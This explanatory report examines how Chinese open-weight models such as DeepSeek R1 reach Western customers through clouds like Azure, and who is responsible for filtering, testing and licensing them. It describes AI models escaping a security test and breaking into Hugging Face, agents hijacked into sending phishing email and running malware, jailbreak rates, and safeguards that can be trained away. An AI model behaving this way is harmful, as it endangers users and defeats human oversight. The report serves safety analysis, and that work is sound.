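# Chinese open-weight models on Western clouds: who is responsible for their safety

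## How a Chinese open-weight model reaches a Western customer

Several Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the AI models they train for anyone to download. American companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run copies of those models in their own data centres and sell access to businesses. A Western firm can therefore build a product on a DeepSeek model without opening an account with DeepSeek, sending it any data or paying it anything.

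The Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and names GLM 5.3 (from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu), Kimi K3 (from Moonshot AI), DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. People often call such models "open source", but Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the label is loose, because the developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves.

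When OpenAI or Anthropic sells its own closed model directly, one company trains the model, runs it, filters its inputs and outputs, and can change any of this later. When a Chinese model runs on an American cloud, different companies do these jobs, and they may never have been in contact. Who is responsible for the model's safety then depends on how they have divided the work.

### Four parties and one request

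The releasing lab is the company that trained the model and published its weights. A host runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. The deployer is the business that builds a product on the model, and the end user is the person who uses that product.

Suppose a hotel chain builds a help-desk chatbot on a DeepSeek model that it rents from an American cloud. When a guest types a question about late checkout, it goes first to the hotel chain's software. The software adds the system prompt (the chain's standing instructions to the model) and perhaps the guest's booking record, then sends everything to the cloud with a secret key that identifies the chain's account. The hotel chain, as the deployer, controls every step up to this point.

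The cloud checks the key. Somebody at the hotel chain opened the account by accepting the cloud's terms and giving payment details, and the cloud can suspend it. But the cloud's customer is the hotel chain, and the cloud usually doesn't know who the guest is. If a guest misbehaves, the cloud can cut off the whole chain or ask the chain to deal with it, but only the chain, as the deployer, can easily ban one guest.

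The text next goes through an input filter, a separate classifier that is typically much smaller than the main model. The filter scores the text against categories such as violence or sexual content. If a score passes a threshold, the cloud returns an error and the text never reaches the DeepSeek model. The host builds the classifier. Some hosts switch it on by default, while others leave it to the deployer to attach.

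The text then reaches the model, whose answer depends on three parties. DeepSeek trained the weights, the host chose which version to load (and may have given it further training), and the hotel chain wrote the instructions that accompany each question. The answer goes through an output filter, which works like the input filter and raises the same question of who switched it on. It then returns to the hotel chain's software, where the chain can run its own checks before the guest sees the answer.

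For billing, the cloud needs to record at least the account, the time and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The cloud's policy and the deployer's settings determine whether it also stores the text, for how long, and whether anyone looks at it. These details matter because some abuse becomes visible only over hundreds of requests.

DeepSeek has no part in any of this after publication. It receives neither the guest's question nor the log, and it may not know that the hotel chain exists. The licences allow this. Current flagship Chinese models mostly carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which place almost no limits on use, modification or redistribution, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports one exception, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which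 obliges large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the lab. That clause keeps the lab involved after publication, though Sharma presents it as a way for Moonshot to earn money from weights it gives away.

### What could stop a harmful request

Now suppose a fraudster asks the hotel chatbot to write a message in the hotel's name that will trick guests into entering their card details on a fake payment page.

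The model itself may refuse. Labs train models to decline some requests, and these safeguards are part of the weights, so they work on any server, even one with no internet connection. But they are unreliable, and the fraudster may get his message by claiming he needs it for a staff training exercise. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the refusals away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The fraudster in the hotel example cannot do this because he can reach the model only through the chatbot, but the host could, and so could a criminal who downloaded his own copy.

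The serving safeguards are the filters, monitoring, logging and account bans that the host or deployer puts around the model. The input filter could catch the fraudster's request if it has been trained to recognise fraud, but one built to detect hate speech and sexual content may well miss it. Fraud is harder to detect with an output filter that examines only the answer, because a good phishing message looks like an ordinary payment reminder. Monitoring might detect repeated phishing messages from the same account, but only after many have gone out.

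Contract terms let a cloud act after its service has been misused, but they don't block the request itself. The cloud's terms forbid the hotel chain to use the service for fraud, and the chain's own terms presumably forbid its guests to do so. If a guest does it anyway, the cloud may close the chain's account, and the chain may have to explain why it let strangers use its chatbot this way. That risk gives a business with a reputation to protect a real incentive to add checks, but a fraudster with a stolen credit card can ignore it.

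The harm also depends on what the deployer has connected to the model. A fraudster using a chatbot that can only display text must still find his victims and send the message himself, but if the chatbot can email every guest with a booking, a single failure of the filters does far more damage. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", pointing to the permissions an agent receives and the isolated environments in which it runs. The deployer sets most of those permissions on a rented model.

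### Why the host can patch and the lab cannot

Suppose a researcher discovers wording that makes the DeepSeek model write phishing messages every time. The host's engineers can add that wording to the input filter, and the update will apply to the next request from any customer whose traffic goes through the filter. They can also tighten a threshold or withdraw the model from sale. They can do all this because the requests pass through machines that the host controls.

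DeepSeek has no such point of control. Each download is a separate copy of the model's weights, which the lab cannot update or switch off remotely. Sharma observes that anyone with a copy can duplicate it, run it on their own machines and keep it forever. Khawam (2026) states in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers in general lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

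The lab can train a better-behaved model and publish it, but each holder of the old weights decides whether to switch, and old versions stay in service. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives weekly figures from OpenRouter, an American router, which passes each request to one of several hosts. In the week to 22 November 2026, its busiest model was DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, with 65 trillion tokens. The name suggests a revision from 17 October. The plain V4.1-Flash still came second, with 15.4 trillion tokens, down only 1 percent from the week before. These figures don't imply a fault in the older model, but if it had one, a great deal of traffic would have stayed on it after a corrected release.

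The quick repair protects only the host's own customers. The model will still write the message for anyone who uses it through a different host or runs their own copy.

### Four ways to run the same model

The hotel chain had four ways to use the model, and not all of them required a cloud. They differ mainly in who comes between the model's weights and the user.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who can filter and log | Who can change the model |
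|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own service in China | The releasing lab | The lab, and the deployer within its own product | The lab, for all customers of the service |
| A managed cloud service, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company | The cloud company and the deployer | The cloud company, on its own copy |
| An inference company (Together AI, Fireworks AI) or a router (OpenRouter) | Whichever host takes the request | That host, the router if there is one, and the deployer | That host, on its own copy |
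| The deployer's own servers | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer |

When DeepSeek serves its own model, it is both lab and host, and it can put a filter around the model. Western critics of this route usually object to the risk to users' data. Users send in proprietary code and business plans, and War on the Rocks notes that China's National Intelligence Law can oblige Chinese labs to assist the state's intelligence work. A model that runs on American servers is much less likely to pass its users' data straight to China, and the two House committees themselves accept this, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But moving the model to an American host does not make it refuse a fraudster's requests. The move also leaves behind any serving safeguards the lab ran in China, so the new host has to supply its own or go without.

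Inference companies, which mainly run models made by others, sell much the same service as a managed cloud. A router adds uncertainty because it may send identical requests to hosts with different filters.

A deployer that runs the model on its own servers has no outside host, and some customers want that. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but this meant sending them real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the work. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. None of the sensitive data had to leave the company. The episode is a fair argument for open weights,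 but it also shows that a self-hosted model has no outside filter, which would be equally true for an attacker with the same file.

### How much use there is

Nobody has a full count of how much Western businesses use Chinese open-weight models. Most available figures come from OpenRouter, which publishes how many tokens each model handles.

Hall reports that Mozilla found seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 percent of token requests from the United States that month went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In July, Bloomberg put Chinese models alone at roughly 60 percent of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The two figures are easy to confuse,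 but Uren's includes American and European open-weight models, so the Chinese share in his data must be somewhat lower.

According to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter for good around 19 March 2026 and accounted for about two-thirds of worldwide use by July. In the November week that Yicai Global covers, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, up from 7.18 trillion in the same week a year earlier. Six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of those tokens, or 53 percent, not counting any smaller Chinese models. Price explains part of the shift to Chinese models. Uren cites the House committees' finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

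OpenRouter's data, however, leave out the labs' own services, cloud platforms, companies' own servers and consumer apps, according to Yicai Global. They therefore miss a hotel chain that buys DeepSeek directly from Microsoft or Amazon. The totals also do not separate DeepSeek requests that an American host answered from those that went to DeepSeek's own servers, which is the distinction that matters for safety.

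These omissions distort the Chinese share in both directions. Many firms buy closed models directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through the big clouds, and Journal du Net suspects that this is why OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter. To that extent, OpenRouter's figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models from all countries account for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4 percent of revenue. That share of use is well below what OpenRouter's figures alone would suggest.

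Yet the router's data also leave out anyone who runs the weights privately, and some of that use is large. Airbnb told the House investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS, the company uses Chinese models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a Qwen model to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them, so a tally of spending on Chinese AI would not include this use.

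Downloads are another measure, with a different weakness, because a copy that sits unused on a student's laptop counts the same as one that serves millions of people. A Stanford analysis, summarised by The Decoder, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of all downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. It also found that 63 percent of the new fine-tuned models (models adapted by further training) on the site in September 2025 were based on a Chinese model.

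Models derived from Chinese weights are the hardest to count. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Uren reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own proprietary coding model. A programmer who uses that model relies on Chinese weights but would not appear in a count of Kimi's traffic.

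## DeepSeek: what protects its own service and what comes with the weights

A host that downloads DeepSeek's weights does not get the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. DeepSeek has published results from a 2025 test in which its researchers gave its R1 model harmful questions worded to get past its refusals. R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9 percent of the questions without the filters and 4.3 percent with them.

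R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek released the weights in January 2025 with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, and DeepSeek's team added safety information in response to the reviewers' comments. One table uses scores that the researchers collected in April 2025, so companies that hosted R1 in the first weeks after its release did not have the finished safety report.

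### What DeepSeek trained into the model

Some of the safety work happens before training. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), quotes DeepSeek's statement that automatic filters remove hate speech, pornography and violence from the raw training text. Stanford's assessors gave DeepSeek credit for naming the method and its purpose but not for explaining how it works, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the filtering is.

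The refusals come later, through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kind that score well. To score safety automatically, DeepSeek trained a separate model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, using 106,000 prompts with labelled answers, according to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. That model scored R1's whole output, including the reasoning, during the last stage of its training, but only for the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. The researchers warn that a longer run may teach a model to exploit the scorer instead of improving. They also acknowledge that further training of a public model could undo its built-in protections.

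### The risk-control system

DeepSeek's own service adds a second layer, which the researchers call a risk-control system. After each turn of a conversation, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords common in ethical and safety matters. If any match, the system puts the question and R1's answer into a prewritten prompt and sends it to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model. V3 checks the answer against eleven standards and lists the numbers of any that the answer breaks. The system uses this list to decide whether to retract the answer.

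The standards cover hatred, self-harm, weapons, hacking, online fraud, and bad medical or financial advice, among other things. One requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, and another forbids any help with bypassing network restrictions. The last rule makes sense for a service in China, but an American host might well drop it. The researchers say that deployers can write their own standards.

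The first step is a weak point because V3 reviews an answer only if the user's question contains words on the list. If the fraudster at the hotel chatbot asks for a friendly payment reminder and uses none of those words, V3 won't check the answer against the standard on online fraud. The review also happens after R1 has answered, so a user may have read the text before the system withdraws it.

A competent host could build something similar, because DeepSeek printed the review prompt in full and V3 is open-weight. The host would have to write its own keyword list, since DeepSeek describes its own only in general terms, and pay to run a second large model on every conversation the list flags.

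### What the system changes

To measure the effect, DeepSeek's researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from discrimination to cybercrime, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each response safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human judges on more than 95 percent of a sample. The researchers then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

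| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Refused, direct questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
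| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |

The figures for other companies' models include the effect of any filters those companies apply, so the fair comparison is with DeepSeek's full service, which does well. But a business that rents R1 from a host with no filter of its own gets the performance in the first row.

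The researchers call R1's built-in safety "moderate" because R1 alone comes close to GPT-4o on direct questions. The jailbreak results don't support that description, since R1 alone gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o and more than twice as often as V3. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so the difference presumably comes from the later training that made R1 a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, also found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, with some evidence that it was much less safe than V3. In the same study, R1 wrote jailbreaks that worked on models from Google and Meta, so a poorly guarded copy of R1 can also be used to attack other companies' models.

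Some of DeepSeek's written conclusions apply to its service but not to the weights. For example, it says that R1 performs exceptionally well on illegal and criminal requests. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6 percent of those questions with the service's risk control and 28.9 percent without it, which was the highest rate of any model tested.

The system adds safety largely by refusing. It raises refusals of direct questions from 5.6 to 27.3 percent, and the researchers consider a refusal second best, since a careful answer can warn the user about the risk. The before-and-after figures don't show how often the system would refuse innocent questions. A host would want to know that before copying the design, because customers who get too many refusals can switch to another host with the same model.

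R1 averages 95.0 out of 100 on six public safety tests with risk control and 85.9 without it. The entire drop comes from one test, HarmBench, where R1's score falls from 89.3 to 35.0. The researchers attribute much of this weakness to copyright, because R1 will write out song lyrics on request, which is less alarming than helping with a weapon. When they scored R1 with its reasoning hidden, its HarmBench score without risk control rose from 35.0 to 58.0. This is useful to a host, which can choose whether to show customers the reasoning.

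### What DeepSeek advises hosts to do

After describing the risk-control system, DeepSeek's researchers recommend that developers who deploy R1 in a service "implement a similar risk control system". After presenting the jailbreak results, they extend this advice to anyone who builds a service on an open model, reasoning that a locally run model has no such system.

They don't specify which harms a filter must catch or how many errors are acceptable, and they don't call for anyone to test the result or report it. They also address "developers", and when a cloud rents R1 to a hotel chain, that could mean the cloud, the chain or both, so each could reasonably assume that the other has handled the filtering.

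A company that offers R1 without a filter can no longer claim it wasn't warned, because DeepSeek has published both the warning and the failure rate behind it. But the warning is a recommendation in a scientific paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, and a host that ignores it breaks no agreement with DeepSeek.

### What the licences settle

The agreement between DeepSeek and a host is the licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that programmers have used for decades. Many of Alibaba's Qwen models use the longer Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences set few conditions. Most concern paperwork, such as keeping the copyright notice in any copy a company passes on, and none concerns filters, testing or monitoring.

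The MIT licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty. This excludes promises that a law of sale might otherwise imply, such as fitness for a particular purpose. The licence also excludes the authors' liability for damage arising from the software's use, whether the claim is based on a contract or on a civil wrong such as negligence.

Apache 2.0 has much the same effect but is more explicit about the recipient's responsibilities. The recipient alone must decide whether using or redistributing the work is appropriate, and it assumes the risks of doing so. It may offer its customers a warranty or indemnity, and charge for it, but only in its own name. If that promise leads to a claim against the original authors, the recipient must indemnify them.

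The clauses make it fairly clear that if R1 helps a criminal write a phishing message and the host loses money over it, the host will struggle to recover anything from DeepSeek. They determine much less about everyone else's rights. The hotel chain's rights depend on its contract with the cloud. A guest who typed her card number into the fake payment page never accepted any licence, so the disclaimer may not bind her, and Apache 2.0 expressly makes an exception where the applicable law requires liability.

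The licences also don't assign the safety work to anyone. DeepSeek doesn't promise that R1 is safe to sell, and the host makes no commitment to DeepSeek to check whether it is.

### The US government's tests

The main outside tests of DeepSeek's models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 30 September 2025, CAISI published results for R1, a revision called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1, alongside four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, even the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

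CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. DeepSeek's own safety report does not cover hijacking, and its risk-control system would be a poor defence because it checks for keywords in the user's question, which is harmless in these attacks. A deployer that connects a DeepSeek model to its email needs a different kind of protection, starting with tight limits on what the agent may do.

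The announcement has a political purpose. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presents the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". This is not a reason to discount the numbers, because DeepSeek, which has the opposite interest, measured an 85.9 percent failure rate for the original R1 in its own test.

How these results apply to a Western cloud customer depends on which copy of the model CAISI tested. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself for the 2025 evaluation instead of using the vendors' online services. For a later study, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), the testers downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers. They sent no requests to DeepSeek's service or to any third-party host, and they caution that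 such services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

In the July safeguard tests, the American models kept the filters that their developers apply for the public, while the testers added none to the Chinese models. The tests fairly reflect what a customer gets from OpenAI compared with a bare download. But they compare a complete service with a set of weights, so part of the gap may be due to the missing filters rather than to differences in training.

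CAISI's results apply most directly to hosts that run the original weights with no filter, and customers of those hosts should expect roughly what CAISI found. A host that adds a working filter should have a lower jailbreak rate, perhaps much lower, judging by DeepSeek's own figures, but the size of the reduction can't be estimated from CAISI's results. A host that has trained the model further would need to test its own version, because it is no longer the model CAISI tested.

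CAISI has published less evidence on newer DeepSeek models. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published in May covers only capability and cost. It put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months. A lab's scores can make its model look better than it is, so the R1 safety scores also call for caution. In late November 2026, NIST's list of CAISI publications included no later evaluation devoted to a DeepSeek model, although V4.1-Flash was by then the most used model on OpenRouter.

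CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 and other models in its GLM-5.2 assessment. It found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than DeepSeek V4 and the other Chinese models, though still far more than the American ones. It also judged GLM-5.2 probably more resistant to hijacking than DeepSeek V4 and the other open-weight models it tested.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked for working software exploits without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI treats its figures as a minimum for what misuse could achieve, since anyone who hosts the weights can remove the refusals. It also notes that Z.ai published no safeguard results for the model. DeepSeek's report on R1 was generously worded, but it gave hosts a good deal of useful information by comparison.

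### Alibaba's filter for others to use

DeepSeek told hosts to build a filter, and Alibaba's Qwen team has published one that hosts can download. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models built only to assess whether a prompt or an answer is safe. They come in three sizes, the largest with 8 billion weights, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic-language models. DeepSeek-V3, the model used for reviewing in DeepSeek's system, has 671 billion. Because Qwen3Guard is so much smaller, a host could use it to check every request, instead of only those that contain a suspicious word.

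There are two versions, Generative and Stream. Generative classifies a prompt or a finished answer by safety and category of harm, and for an answer it also labels whether the model refused. Stream checks an answer while the main model is writing it, reassessing everything so far after each new token, so a host can cut the answer off partway. DeepSeek's system retracts an answer only after it is complete.

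Qwen3Guard sorts text into three classes: safe, unsafe and controversial. The Qwen team added the controversial class because companies disagree about what to block. A children's tutoring service, for example, may want to block things that a newspaper needs to discuss. Each host therefore has to decide how to treat controversial text. *PGuard* (2026), which compares its own filter with Qwen3Guard, counts it as unsafe. A host that counted it as safe would block less with the same software, so a customer whose host uses Qwen3Guard still needs to ask how it treats controversial text.

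The Qwen team reports the best results of any such filter in English, Chinese and a multilingual test, though these are again a lab's scores for its own product. The Generative version works on ordinary text, so a host could use it with a DeepSeek model as easily as with a Qwen one. A host could also download a Qwen model without the filter, because Alibaba publishes the two separately.

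## Microsoft Azure: a default filter and two classes of model

Microsoft added DeepSeek-R1 to its Azure cloud in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek published the weights. The model joined more than 1,800 others in Azure AI Foundry (now Microsoft Foundry), where businesses choose AI models and rent access to them, and they could set up R1 in less than a minute.

Microsoft said in its launch announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog*, that R1 had already undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft also mentioned automated assessments of the model's behaviour and extensive security reviews, and promised a content filter that would be on by default, with an opt-out.

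In the announcement, Microsoft did not disclose the test results, including how often R1 had failed, or whether it had changed anything because of them. Because DeepSeek's own safety report was still unfinished, the first customers had little to rely on except Microsoft's assurance.

### What Microsoft checked

Microsoft describes some of the checks in a post on its security blog. It scans its most prominent models for hidden malware, software vulnerabilities, backdoors and signs of tampering. For R1, it also had experts examine the source code and red teams attack the system.

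Most of this work protects the customer's computers from the model. That protection is reasonable when a company runs a large file from a source it doesn't know, because an attacker can hide malicious code in it. But a model could pass all four scans and still write a phishing message for anyone who asks. The automated assessments of behaviour may have covered that risk, but Microsoft doesn't say what they measured.

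Microsoft also concedes in the post that no scan can catch everything. It advises customers to base their trust in a model above all on their opinion of the company that made it. For R1 that company is DeepSeek, which the hotel chain from the earlier example may know very little about.

The post is much firmer about data. Microsoft runs the models on its own servers with no live connection to the labs, and it doesn't share customers' logs with them.

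### The warning in the catalogue

Microsoft also sells R1-0528, the revised version of R1. Its catalogue entry, Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, last updated in December 2025, is far less reassuring than the launch announcement. Microsoft writes that it and outside researchers have found R1 to be "less aligned than other models". It says the model seems to have had less of the refinement that makes answers safe and appropriate, so R1 is more likely to produce harmful content and scores lower on safety and jailbreak tests. This agrees with CAISI's jailbreak tests of R1-0528.

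Microsoft recommends using its content filter with the model and tells customers to run their own evaluations on their production systems. It also warns that the visible reasoning may contain more harmful material than the final answer, and suggests that customers consider hiding it. DeepSeek's HarmBench scores support that advice, but the deployer has to make the change.

The launch claim and the warning can both be true, since a red team's job is to find weaknesses, and publishing them is better than withholding them. Still, someone who read only the announcement would probably have concluded that R1 had passed. Microsoft retrained a separate version of R1, called MAI-DS-R1, but its advice on R1-0528 relies on the filter and the customer's own care.

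### What the default filter checks

Azure's filter checks both the prompt and the answer. Microsoft used to call it a content filter and now calls it Guardrails, the name Amazon uses for its own product. Azure's filter looks for four main categories of harmful text: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The violence category includes weapons and terrorism.

The classifiers rate text in each category as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* says low severity includes stereotyping and mild violence in fiction. Medium includes intimidating language towards a group and moderate promotion of harm, and high covers explicit and severe harmful instructions. By default, Azure blocks anything rated medium or high, so it should block instructions for an attack but allow a fight scene in a children's story.

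Other classifiers check for specific problems, such as jailbreak attempts or copied text and code. Microsoft says the default settings apply to all models and are also meant to counter prompt injection by users and the reproduction of protected material.

None of the filter's published categories covers fraud or malware, so Azure's default filter would probably let through both the fraudster's request for a friendly payment reminder and the model's answer. DeepSeek's own risk-control system does have a standard on online fraud.

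If the filter is down or too slow, Azure returns the answer unfiltered, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the models Microsoft sells directly. The response includes an error notice, which the deployer's software has to check for. The hotel's chatbot therefore keeps working during a fault, but without that check it will pass unfiltered answers to guests.

When an answer appears on screen piece by piece, as it does in most chatbots, Azure sends each segment as the model completes it and stops if the filter detects a problem. A user may therefore read the beginning of an answer before Azure blocks the rest.

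Azure has a check to guard against agent hijacking by detecting what Microsoft calls indirect attacks, but it works only if the deployer embeds and formats documents as required. Azure can also scan what an agent sends to its tools and what comes back. In June 2026, Microsoft still classed these scans as a preview and offered them only for agents that customers develop in its agent service.

If the deployer gives an agent its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the model's. For example, if the hotel chain sets up strict checks on its DeepSeek model and then assigns a looser guardrail to the agent that answers emails, Azure applies only the looser one to that agent.

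### Who can weaken or switch off the filter

Any customer can adjust the severity thresholds without asking Microsoft. Moving a threshold from medium to high, for example, lets medium-severity content through.

Microsoft's guide has the filter labels backwards, at least in its June 2026 version, so someone who relied on it to choose the strictest setting would get the weakest. The Low setting blocks the most because it flags everything of low severity and above, while High flags only the worst content. Yet Microsoft calls Low the least restrictive setting and High the most restrictive.

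Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter partly or fully off. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it sets further requirements that it doesn't specify. This prevents a fraudster with a stolen credit card from simply turning the filter off, though he could still raise the thresholds. A large company with a good reason, such as a social network that needs a model to classify hate speech, can apply.

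The approval rule doesn't match Microsoft's instructions for its older "classic" system. Microsoft says customers of that system can switch off the filter on an individual serverless endpoint, a connection to a model that Microsoft runs and bills by use. It also warns that customers who connect through any interface other than the standard one must add the filter separately, or it won't run.

Microsoft first offered R1 through a serverless endpoint, and this switch was presumably the opt-out mentioned in the launch announcement. The current approval rule is stricter, but a company that set up R1 in 2025 should check whether its filter is on.

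Microsoft also monitors for repeated misuse. For the OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft says authorised employees can review flagged content, and it emails the customer if they confirm abuse. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. The DeepSeek models presumably have similar monitoring, because customers need approval to modify abuse monitoring on any model Microsoft sells directly.

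The hotel chain still has to find the fraudster itself. Microsoft's security product, Defender for Cloud, can help by sending the chain's security staff the suspicious prompt and the IP address it came from.

### Two classes of model

The protections described so far depend partly on whether Microsoft sells the model directly. Microsoft says it has evaluated the models in this group against its Responsible AI standards. All other models in the catalogue are "Non-Microsoft Products", which Microsoft has not evaluated. It names open models from Hugging Face and Fireworks AI as examples.

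| | Sold directly by Microsoft | Non-Microsoft Products |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | By Microsoft | Usually by the supplier |
| Terms | Microsoft's Product Terms and the model's licence | The supplier's terms |
| Support | Microsoft, with service-level agreements | Usually the supplier, to varying standards |
| Default filter | On, and Microsoft must approve switching it off | Depends on how the customer runs the model |
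| Chinese models | DeepSeek and Kimi | DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and GLM, through Fireworks AI |

Microsoft says that Non-Microsoft Products make up the vast majority of the catalogue. The label means that Microsoft has not evaluated the model's safety itself and that the customer must rely on someone else's evaluation. It doesn't mark a model as unsafe, since it also applies to Anthropic's Claude models.

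Using an open model from Hugging Face on Azure is closer to running it on one's own servers than to renting a finished service. The model's supplier may be a small lab or a volunteer. The customer runs the model on virtual machines rented from Microsoft by the hour, with no built-in filter. The customer can connect Microsoft's filtering service, but has to set it up and pay for it separately. Microsoft refers customers who need help to Hugging Face's forum or support team.

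In its catalogue overview, Microsoft is unclear about which terms cover the models it sells directly. It says that it sells them under its Product Terms, but further down the page it says that they "aren't subject to Azure service terms" and that the licence supplied with each model governs its use. Microsoft lists R1-0528 under the MIT licence, which excludes all warranties.

Microsoft says elsewhere that both its general terms for generative AI services and specific terms for directly sold models apply to those models. The MIT licence probably covers the weights and Microsoft's terms the service, but a customer will need to read the contract to find out who is liable for a failure.

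The same uncertainty affects indemnities. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over the output of its AI services. *Content filtering overview* says that customers may need to use Microsoft's filter for copied code to qualify. It doesn't say whether the promise covers DeepSeek models, so customers can't assume that it does. Even if it did, copyright cover wouldn't help the hotel chain if a guest lost money to a phishing message.

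### Where the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models sit

In May 2026 Microsoft listed six DeepSeek models that it sold directly: R1, R1-0528, V3-0324, V3.1, V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale. It also sold Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 directly, but no Qwen model.

All of these models except the original R1 were previews. Microsoft's usual notice for preview features says they come without a service-level agreement and are not recommended for production. If the notice applies to these models, most of the DeepSeek range lacks one of the main advantages of buying directly from Microsoft.

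Microsoft now lists prices for newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of V4 Flash, and by September 2026 it also listed prices for Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 Code. Microsoft probably sells these directly too, but the price lists don't confirm this. An earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, is certainly sold directly, because Savage (2025), a Microsoft employee, announced it as a "direct from Azure model".

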